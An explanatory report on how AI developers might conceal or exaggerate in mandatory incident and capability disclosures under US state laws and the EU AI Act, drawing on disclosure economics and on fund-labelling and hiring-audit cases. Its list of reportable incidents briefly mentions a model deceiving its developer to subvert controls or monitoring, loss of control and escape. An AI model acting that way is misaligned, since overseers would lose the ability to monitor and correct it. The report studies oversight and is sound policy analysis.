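# Strategic misreporting in mandatory AI disclosure and incident reporting

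## What AI developers must report and who decides what counts

Mandatory AI disclosure laws require companies that build AI systems to tell a government or the public about accidents, the precautions they take and what the systems can do. Most of these laws are new. California's law for the largest developers took effect in January 2026, and very similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has its own rules, some already in force and some that legislators have delayed until the end of 2027. Few other places have many such rules. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

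These laws share a weakness with older laws on company accounts, data breaches and vehicle crashes. The company that holds the facts also writes the report, and it usually decides whether it must report at all.

### Misreporting, error and secrecy

Misreporting means giving an audience a false picture, either in a report or by failing to report. Overclaiming is reporting more capability, safety or AI use than exists. Underclaiming is understating the number or severity of incidents, or the extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. A company can do both with the same model, for example by telling customers that it is uniquely capable and telling a regulator that it is ordinary.

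Misreporting is strategic when the company chooses it and gains from it. Otherwise it is error, as when an engineer misreads a log or a lawyer misjudges a definition. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart, because a missing report looks the same whatever the reason. The state laws make some allowance for honest mistakes. They ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. They have no matching exception for missed incident reports, but they still protect honest ignorance, because the reporting deadline starts only once the company has learned something that obliges it to report.

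A developer may lawfully redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, but the developer still decides what to redact, and a large redaction with little explanation can come close to misreporting.

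That is an example of self-classification, a rule under which the reporting company decides whether it, its product or an event falls into the regulated category.

### Three subjects and their audiences

AI developers must report on incidents, safety practices and capabilities. They report incidents to regulators in confidence. The main disclosure about safety practices is the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Capability disclosures include the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Under the state laws, developers publish their safety and capability disclosures mostly on their own websites, where customers, investors and the public read the same text.

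Investors also receive securities filings, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Customers get sales material and contracts. A statement written for one audience often reaches another with different concerns. For example, a developer that tells investors its model finds software vulnerabilities better than any rival's also gives regulators information about the risk of cyberattacks.

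Some capability information never becomes public. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses that other schedule in California, while the agency must agree to it in New York and Illinois.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 set the pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three statutes as sharing one core template, and their definitions are nearly word for word the same. The statutory text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning.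 A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. The statutes list four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
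2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Together, these definitions leave a good deal out. For example, the theft of a frontier model's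 weights is not an incident of the first kind if nobody is hurt.

The deadlines differ more than the definitions do. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours, but counts only from when the developer learns such facts. A company can delay a formal determination, for example by holding another meeting, more easily than it can delay learning the facts. New York's "or" probably means whichever comes first, although the drafters did not specify this, as they did in the registration section with "whichever occurs earlier." In all three states, developers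 have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The public instead gets an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, on 1 January 2028 in New York and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois.

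Some accounts of New York's RAISE Act are out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version that covered developers with more than $100 million in computing costs and set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths. The final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), replaced both thresholds with California's definitions.

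### The European rules

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report a serious incident, which is its counterpart to the critical safety incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions. The European one covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
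- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much wider than the American one in that a single injured person is enough to meet it. It is narrower in that it mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses, whereas the fourth American category can cover a deceptive model before anyone is hurt.

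The first duty is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or policing, to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page gave August 2026 as the start date, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the obligations to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

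Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which belongs to Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) adds that the regulation leaves unchanged any date it does not specifically address. Taken literally, then, the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of a category of system that has no legal effect until December 2027. In practice, most likely nobody will owe an Article 73 report before then.

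The second duty did not change, and it is the one that matters for the companies behind the best-known chatbots. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. EU law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Commitment 9 of a voluntary code of practice gives the details on incident reporting, but companies that do not sign the code must still report. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) records that the Commission issued a matching form on 4 November 2025.

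| Rule and start | Who is covered | What the company reports | To whom | Deadline | Public? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework and risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Incidents no, frameworks yes | $1 million per violation |
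| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Same | Same, plus a registration statement from large developers | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, 1 January 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) | Same | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Same, with a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
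| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No | National law sets it; €15 million or 3% of world turnover for breach of a provider's general duties |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9, under Article 55 duties in force since August 2025 | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Serious incidents and corrective measures | The Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days by severity, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | No | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, under the Act itself |

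### The path of a report

A report can go wrong at six points between an event and a regulator's file. With few exceptions, the company alone makes the judgment at the first four.

The first question is whether the law covers the company. Only the developer knows how many operations went into a training run, and the $500 million revenue test requires adding up the revenue of affiliates. California's legislators evidently saw this difficulty, because they told the state's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify when it recommends changes. Registration helps a little. New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so rivals and journalists can notice who is missing. An Illinois developer that fails to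 file when required faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Reporting deadlines start only once a company notices an incident, and automatic monitoring misses many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The European code requires signatories to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases and to give users a channel for complaints. The state laws require only that large developers describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. That was before the first of the state laws took effect, and companies may well have internal procedures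 they do not publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had AI-specific incident protocols with set thresholds for escalation.

The developer then decides whether the event counts as a reportable incident. The state reporting forms must include the reasons an incident qualifies, so a developer files only after concluding that the event meets the definition. If it concludes that the event falls short, the regulator receives no report, and the reporting sections of the three statutes don't require the developer to file, or even keep, a record of that decision. For the fourth category, the developer has to judge whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and honest engineers could disagree about that.

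The company also chooses the report's wording. Besides the date and the reasons, the states require a "short and plain statement" and, on the reporting form, a note of whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The European code requires much more detail: a timeline, the chain of events, the affected parties, the model's part in the incident and an analysis of root causes. In the three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, whereas a signatory to the code must keep updating its report until the matter closes. Early accident reports tend to be wrong, so when corrections are optional, an innocent mistake can stand permanently. If the mistake flatters the company, the company has no legal reason to fix it.

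The state takes control at the fifth point, when someone checks the report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. So far verification is the weaker half. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the section that creates this duty gives it no power to inspect a lab or demand its logs. An official with doubts would have to rely on the Attorney General's general powers of investigation or on an employee willing to talk. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's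 Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028. Members of the public can also send in reports, but agencies need not read them, and few outsiders will see what happens inside a lab.

If a developer files a false report or fails to file a required one, the state Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these acts. The fines are small relative to the developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The European maximum of 3% would be $300 million for the larger developer.

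In California and New York, and under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that has trained a model above the threshold and has little revenue must report a critical safety incident within days, but faces no fine under these clauses if it doesn't.

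## When concealment or exaggeration pays

Low fines and self-classification make misreporting easy but not inevitable. According to the economic theory of disclosure, a company will reveal everything it knows, including bad news, even if no law requires it to, but only under strict conditions. When one of those conditions fails, some companies gain by keeping quiet or exaggerating, and the theory can be used to predict roughly which ones.

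### Why silence ought to count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may print the exact number on the box, "at least" some number, or nothing, but may not lie. Buyers should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples in it would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller can do no better than print the true count.

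Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can reveal or conceal each one but can't misstate any. If the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable, the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom's other example of a persuader is a regulated firm facing its regulator.

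Economists call the process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, the rest are judged by their group's average of 2.9, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 do better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal their grades too. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain.

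If AI companies behaved like this, a law against lying would be enough, and a separate duty to disclose would add very little. But the result depends on several assumptions:

- The company can't lie, because anyone can check its statements cheaply.
- Disclosure costs the company nothing.
- The audience knows that the company has the information.
- The audience treats missing information with full suspicion.

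Reputation plays no part in the result. Grossman assumed that the seller would never meet the buyer again, to make the case for concealment as strong as possible. Milgrom concedes that the buyer in the model has an unusual power to verify even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." A state agency that has received no incident report from a developer cannot verify that the developer has reported everything it knows.

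Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the weakest one reported. A developer that runs 200 safety tests and publishes 20 is in a similar position to the salesman. Readers can correctly discount the published results only if they know that the other 180 tests were run.

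### When disclosure costs something

In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) revisits his 1983 model, in which disclosure is costly. He considers the disclosure of information that competitors could use the most compelling example. For an AI developer, a detailed incident report might reveal a training method or show attackers where a system is weak.

Suppose that a company's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that only the company knows it. Disclosure costs c, so a company worth x ends up with x − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, investors pay the average value of all silent companies. The companies with the lowest values gain least from disclosure, so there is some threshold T below which companies stay silent, and the average silent company is worth T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

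T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

When disclosure costs c = 0.1, every company worth less than 0.2 stays silent, and investors value each of them at 0.1. A company worth 0.15 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 0.05, while a company worth 0.3 discloses because it would be left with 0.2. If c is 0.5 or more, no company discloses.

Investors here know that silence means a value below 0.2, so their estimates are right on average, but they can't tell a company worth 0.19 from one worth 0.01. An investor with shares in many companies may not mind, but a safety regulator would, because it most needs to find the worst case.

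Companies as a group would rather not disclose. As Smith points out, disclosure leaves the average price unchanged, so its cost is a pure loss to the companies that pay it. In the example, 80% of companies each spend 0.1 to distinguish themselves from the rest, and they would all be better off if they could commit in advance to saying nothing. This may be one reason an industry would oppose disclosure rules even when many of its members have good news.

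### When nobody knows what the company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold even facts that rivals could not exploit, such as their own earnings forecasts. One explanation is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information to disclose.

Let p be the chance that a company knows its own value, which is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Disclosure is now free, but a company that knows nothing has no way to prove its ignorance. A share 1 − p of companies therefore stays silent out of ignorance, and these companies are worth 1/2 on average. A share pT knows its value, finds it below the threshold T and hides it, and these companies are worth T/2 on average. Investors pay every silent company the average across both groups:

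((1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2) / ((1 − p) + pT)

A company at the threshold must be worth exactly this amount, or it would have a reason to switch. Setting the expression equal to T and multiplying out gives

pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

For p = 0.75, the threshold is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third. A quarter of all companies know nothing and are worth 1/2 on average, and another quarter are hiding values that average 1/6, so the average silent company is worth one third. For p = 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.41.

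| Chance that a company knows (p) | Threshold for silence (T) | Companies hiding something, as a share of all companies | Companies hiding something, as a share of silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 12% | 13% |

Weak monitoring makes it easier for a company to conceal a problem by staying silent. When few companies know what is happening inside their own systems, outsiders have good reason to attribute silence to ignorance, and they treat a silent company almost as an average one. AI developers can plead ignorance fairly easily because automatic monitoring misses many incidents, so a developer that claims not to have noticed one may well be telling the truth.

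Better monitoring can increase concealment before reducing it. As monitoring improves from p = 0.25 to p = 0.75, the share of companies that hide something doubles, because more of them have something to hide, and it falls only after that. The public still learns more at every step, since the share of companies that stay silent for any reason drops from 87% at p = 0.25 to 32% at p = 0.9. A regulator that pays for better detection might therefore catch more companies hiding things in the first few years, which wouldn't mean the policy had failed.

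The model takes p as given, but a company chooses how closely to watch its own systems. If companies are excused for not reporting incidents they didn't know about, some will prefer not to know. A company that has had no incidents can't prove it, so its silence makes the silence of less careful companies more believable.

Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to be informed themselves. Users who notice a model misbehaving and researchers who test it independently could put similar pressure on a developer to disclose.

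### Biased reports and cheap talk

The companies in these models can withhold information but can't lie. Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia relaxed that restriction in a model published in 2000, which *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out in detail. A manager observes the company's earnings and reports them with some bias added. The manager puts a weight x on the share price, which is negative if the manager wants the price to fall, for example before buying shares. A bias of b reduces the manager's payoff by kb²/2.

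If the share price moves by β for each dollar of reported earnings, the manager adds bias until the last dollar of it gains as much as it costs. This gives

b = βx/k.

When investors know x exactly, they can work out the bias and subtract it, so they learn as much from the report as they would from an honest one. The manager still has to inflate the figure, because investors will subtract the expected bias anyway and an honest figure would make the company look worse than it is. The company therefore pays for the inflation even though it misleads no one.

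When investors don't know x, they can't tell how much of a good report is earnings and how much is motive, so they give the report less weight. If earnings have a variance of 1 and reflect the company's value exactly, and x has a variance of s, the weight β satisfies

β + β³s/k² = 1.

With k = 1 and s = 0, β is 1, and investors take the report at full value after correcting for the known bias. With s = 4, β falls to one half. Doubling k, the penalty for bias, raises β to about 0.68. The higher penalty thus makes every report more useful, including the honest ones.

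Managers as a group gain from the freedom to bias their reports only if outsiders are sufficiently unsure which way they lean. Nguyen's condition is that the variance of x, the manager's incentive to bias the report, must exceed the square of its average. Investors can probably guess that a start-up seeking money wants to look impressive. It is harder to tell why a large AI developer warns about the dangers of its own model. The developer may be candid, or it may be advertising how powerful the model is, and some readers will suspect that it wants rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

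Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and can't be checked. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks job applicants how good an employee they would be, and they all answer that they would be good. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides' interests are close enough, but the speaker in effect reveals only which of a few ranges the truth falls into.

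Suppose that a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A regulator wants to match its strictness to the true level, while the developer wants to be treated as if the model were 0.1 safer than it is. The developer can report "fairly safe" or "less safe", and the regulator treats the model as having the average safety of all models that would get the same report. If the boundary between the two reports is a, a developer at the boundary must like both responses equally, so its preferred treatment, a + 0.1, must be halfway between a/2 and (a + 1)/2. This gives a = 0.3. With a preference gap of 0.1, the developer cannot credibly make any finer distinction, so a regulator who hears "fairly safe" learns only that the model's safety is between 0.3 and 1. If the gap were 0.25 or more, the regulator would rationally ignore everything the developer said.

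Much of what companies write about their safety culture is probably close to cheap talk, since a careless company can publish the same sentence as a careful one. Wen and Guo (2026) argue in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* that generative AI has made the problem worse, because companies can now produce sophisticated-sounding claims about AI with almost no effort, whatever they can really do. They suggest comparing such claims with evidence that is harder to fake, such as patents, recruitment and computing equipment.

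Grossman offers another solution for qualities that nobody can verify. A buyer can't inspect how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller can guarantee against breakdowns. If the seller offers less than a full guarantee, rational buyers conclude that the quality is poor. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified kinds of harm, which would cost a careless developer much more than a careful one.

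### The choice under a legal duty

A reporting law adds a penalty for silence. Consider a company that knows it has had a reportable incident. Reporting it costs R, which includes staff time, an investigation and the loss of business if word gets out. If the company says nothing, there is a chance q that someone exposes the incident anyway. The company then pays a fine F and suffers a further loss D, such as lawsuits, cancelled contracts and closer scrutiny from then on. If it cares only about money, it reports if

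R ≤ q(F + D).

A hypothetical developer would lose $30 million by reporting an incident (R). If it concealed the incident and was exposed, it would pay a $1 million fine (F) and lose another $60 million through the reactions of customers, courts and investors (D). It reports only if the chance of exposure is at least 30/61, or about 49%. If the fine were the only penalty, it would not report even if exposure were certain, so nearly all the pressure to report comes from D.

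Doubling the fine to $2 million lowers the required chance of exposure only from 49.2% to 48.4%. A fine of $300 million, the European maximum for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, would lower it to about 8%.

D depends on how much more an incident harms the company if others expose it than if the company reports it. If exposure did only the same $30 million of damage as a report, the company would report only if it thought exposure was at least about 97% likely. Concealment therefore has to carry its own penalty, from the law or from an angry public.

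An R of $30 million may be too high for a report that the regulator keeps confidential, as the three state laws provide. If R were $3 million, a 5% chance of exposure would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. A safe harbour would also lower R. But confidentiality lowers R only to the extent that the company trusts the agency to keep the report secret and not use it to start a prosecution.

The incentive to conceal also depends on timing. Verrecchia explains that managers may care more about the current share price than the company's long-run value because they may leave before that value is realized, or because the company may be about to issue shares or use them to pay for an acquisition. An incident in the month before a large funding round is thus unusually expensive to report, while exposure of a concealed incident might come two years later, when other people are running the company.

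The company also has some influence over q, the chance of exposure. Thousands of customers may notice a fault in a public chatbot, but an incident during internal use of a model may have only a handful of witnesses, all of them employees. When fewer people know, q is lower and the company gains more from saying nothing.

A company that never detects an incident doesn't face this choice, because its reporting period never starts. Verrecchia mentions 1985 work by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite on how a duty to report affects a manager's incentive to gather information. A law that punishes companies for failing to report what they know, but not for failing to find out, weakens their incentive to look for incidents.

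The behaviour of other companies probably also affects R. If few developers report, one report looks like proof of an exceptional failure and customers react strongly, but if every developer reports several incidents a year, another report attracts little notice. An industry could therefore settle into a habit of reporting or of silence, and either could last for years without any change in the law.

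### Different stories for investors and regulators

A developer gains if investors think its model is powerful and regulators think it is harmless. In Fischer and Verrecchia's terms, x is positive for one audience and negative for the other. A company can therefore overclaim to investors and underclaim to regulators with consistent motives. Exaggeration, like concealment, pays if the gain is greater than q(F + D). The gain usually comes immediately, as a sale or a higher valuation, while any exposure comes later.

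Wen and Guo, who study companies listed in mainland China, argue that firms word their legally binding annual reports cautiously and make bolder claims in promotional material, investor-day videos and social media. They use this premise to design software that compares what a company says in each channel.

If investors and regulators read the same statement, the temptations to exaggerate and to conceal work against each other, because a boast that pleases investors may also alarm regulators. Verrecchia cites three papers published between 1989 and 1994 showing that a manager's statements may be more credible when two audiences react to them differently, although the manager still doesn't reveal everything.

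When incident reports are confidential, a developer can more easily tell the regulator one thing and investors another. Investors can't see the reports, and the regulator may not follow the developer's sales presentations closely enough to notice a contradiction. Confidentiality therefore makes reporting an incident less damaging to the developer, but it also makes understating one safer. Which effect is larger would depend mostly on whether the regulator compares the developer's public claims with its private reports.

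A developer may also keep quiet about the capabilities of its best model. Smith describes Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 work on a firm whose good news could provoke someone else to act against it, such as a rival entering its market. In some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate values. If a regulator is the one that might react, a developer with an alarmingly capable model could have reason to stay silent, like one with a poor model, and only those in the middle would publish their results.

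### How well the models fit

Laboratory evidence only partly supports the unravelling argument. In the laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Concealment can therefore benefit a sender even when disclosure is free and everyone knows that the sender has the facts. A regulator of frontier AI seldom gets such feedback, because serious incidents are rare and it may never learn about the ones a company hid.

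The models fit data on real companies in some settings and not in others. Smith suggests that disclosure costs are the better explanation when a company clearly has the information. Firms often redact contracts that they must attach to their filings with the US securities regulator, and managers sometimes refuse to answer questions on conference calls about amounts, places and times. The ignorance model fits drug trials better, because outsiders can't predict when the results will arrive. Redactions in AI safety frameworks look like the redacted contracts, while incident reports look more like drug trial results.

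Earnings forecasts fit neither model well. Managers often volunteer bad news, and Smith cites an estimate by Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often this happens. The possible reasons Smith gives include fear of lawsuits over late news and the wish for a reputation for candour. The early work assumed that managers want only to raise today's share price, even if that lowers future returns, and Verrecchia calls this assumption its "thorniest problem".

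Small changes in the assumptions also change the predictions. Verrecchia notes that more competition increases disclosure in models where a rival is deciding whether to enter a market, but reduces it in models where the rivals are already producing. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's result that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it then harms them more. Other models predict the reverse. Formulas such as 2c are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

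Concern for reputation can strongly discourage misreporting when a company makes frequent disclosures and outsiders later learn the truth. Verrecchia cites a 2000 model by Phillip Stocken in which this concern, over many periods, may be enough to make a manager reveal everything, even when lying carries no direct penalty. Claims about capability come closest to meeting these conditions, since customers test a new model within days of its release. Incident reports are much further from meeting them, because there are few reports and outsiders can rarely check them.

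Some people also obey the law because it is the law. One way to include this is to add a term L, the value the decision-maker places on compliance for its own sake, so that a company reports if R ≤ q(F + D) + L. With the invented figures above and a 20% chance of exposure, the right-hand side is $12.2 million without L, so L would have to be at least $17.8 million for the company to report. Few boards would value compliance that highly. But the people who prepare the report are usually engineers and lawyers who bear little of the $30 million, and a lawyer who files a false statement risks their career. The same company might therefore behave differently depending on whether the safety team or the finance department has the final say.

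## Deciding whether the law applies

The simplest way for a company to avoid reporting an incident is to fall outside the law. A company that concludes the law doesn't cover it escapes every later duty, and it usually files nothing that could turn out to be false. But companies that classify themselves also have a reason to seek coverage if the legal category attracts customers.

### European funds that chose their own label

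The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which took effect in March 2021, requires fund managers to explain how they handle environmental and social matters. Article 8 applies to funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, Article 9 to funds whose objective is sustainable investment, and Article 6 to the rest. Managers chose the article for each fund themselves, and the market soon treated the numbers as grades. The law firm Proskauer, in *Council position on SFDR reform agreed*, describes a widely shared concern that the rules had become a "quasi-labelling regime".

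For more than a year it was unclear whether an Article 9 fund had to hold only sustainable investments. In the summer of 2022 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, specified that it did, apart from cash and hedging. Managers then moved many funds out of Article 9. The fund-research firm Morningstar counted the changes in its quarterly review, *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2022). *Market Insights #12*, from the European fund industry's association, EFAMA, reproduces the counts for the second half of that year.

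| Quarter | Funds moved up from Article 6 to 8 | Funds moved down from Article 9 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | Most of more than 700 changes | 16 |
| Q3 2022 | 315 | 41 |
| Q4 2022 | 85 | 307 |
| Q1 2023 | More than 260 | About 12 |

The 307 funds that left Article 9 in the last quarter of 2022 held €175 billion, or 40% of the category, according to Morningstar. Their portfolios can hardly have changed that much in three months. The regulator, ESMA, had adopted a stricter reading of the label, and the managers either failed it or doubted that they would pass. Some had probably overclaimed, while others had honestly read a vague rule more loosely than ESMA did. A few may have been too cautious. In April 2023 the European Commission clarified that it would set no minimum share of sustainable investments, and Morningstar thought managers might reverse some of the downgrades. Meanwhile, managers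 kept moving funds up into Article 8, for which nobody had set a comparable standard.

Evidence on whether funds' labels match their holdings is mixed. *The Great Green Investment Investigation* (2022), by a group of European newsrooms including Follow the Money, examined 838 Article 9 funds and found that almost half had money in fossil fuels or aviation. The regulation did not ban such holdings outright, so these funds were not necessarily in breach, but their holdings differed from what a buyer would expect. However, *The Power of ESG Transparency* (Becker, Martin and Walter, 2022) found that European funds' sustainability ratings rose relative to those of American funds after the rules took effect. Some managers apparently changed their holdings as well as their labels.

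The EU is replacing the two labels. In November 2025 the Commission proposed three voluntary categories with set criteria, which Proskauer summarises in *SFDR 2.0* (2026). Parliament and Council reached agreement in November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* lists the categories as "sustainable", "transition" and a basic one for funds that only take environmental, social and governance criteria into account. At least 70% of a fund's investments must match its category's strategy, and the fund must exclude harmful sectors. According to Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026), the rules will apply two years after publication, so late 2028 at the earliest. By early 2023 nearly all Article 9 funds already reported aiming for 70% or more, so the threshold alone probably won't exclude many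 of them. Its effect will depend largely on who decides which investments count towards it.

### New York City's hiring law

Employers in New York City have reason to avoid having their hiring software classed as an "automated employment decision tool." Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use such a tool to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary and notify applicants. The rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one has to publish an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, calls this a loophole and says employers are properly outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

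Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure the result. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it underrepresents low-wage work.

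The researchers could not tell how many of the other 95% had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply because they don't know how many employers the law covers. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

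Silence often means that an employer has no covered tool, so, as in Dye's model, employers that do have one lose very little by staying silent.

Publishing a bias audit can cost an employer a lot if the results lead to a discrimination lawsuit. The audits report an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected fell below 0.8, yet auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, would fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

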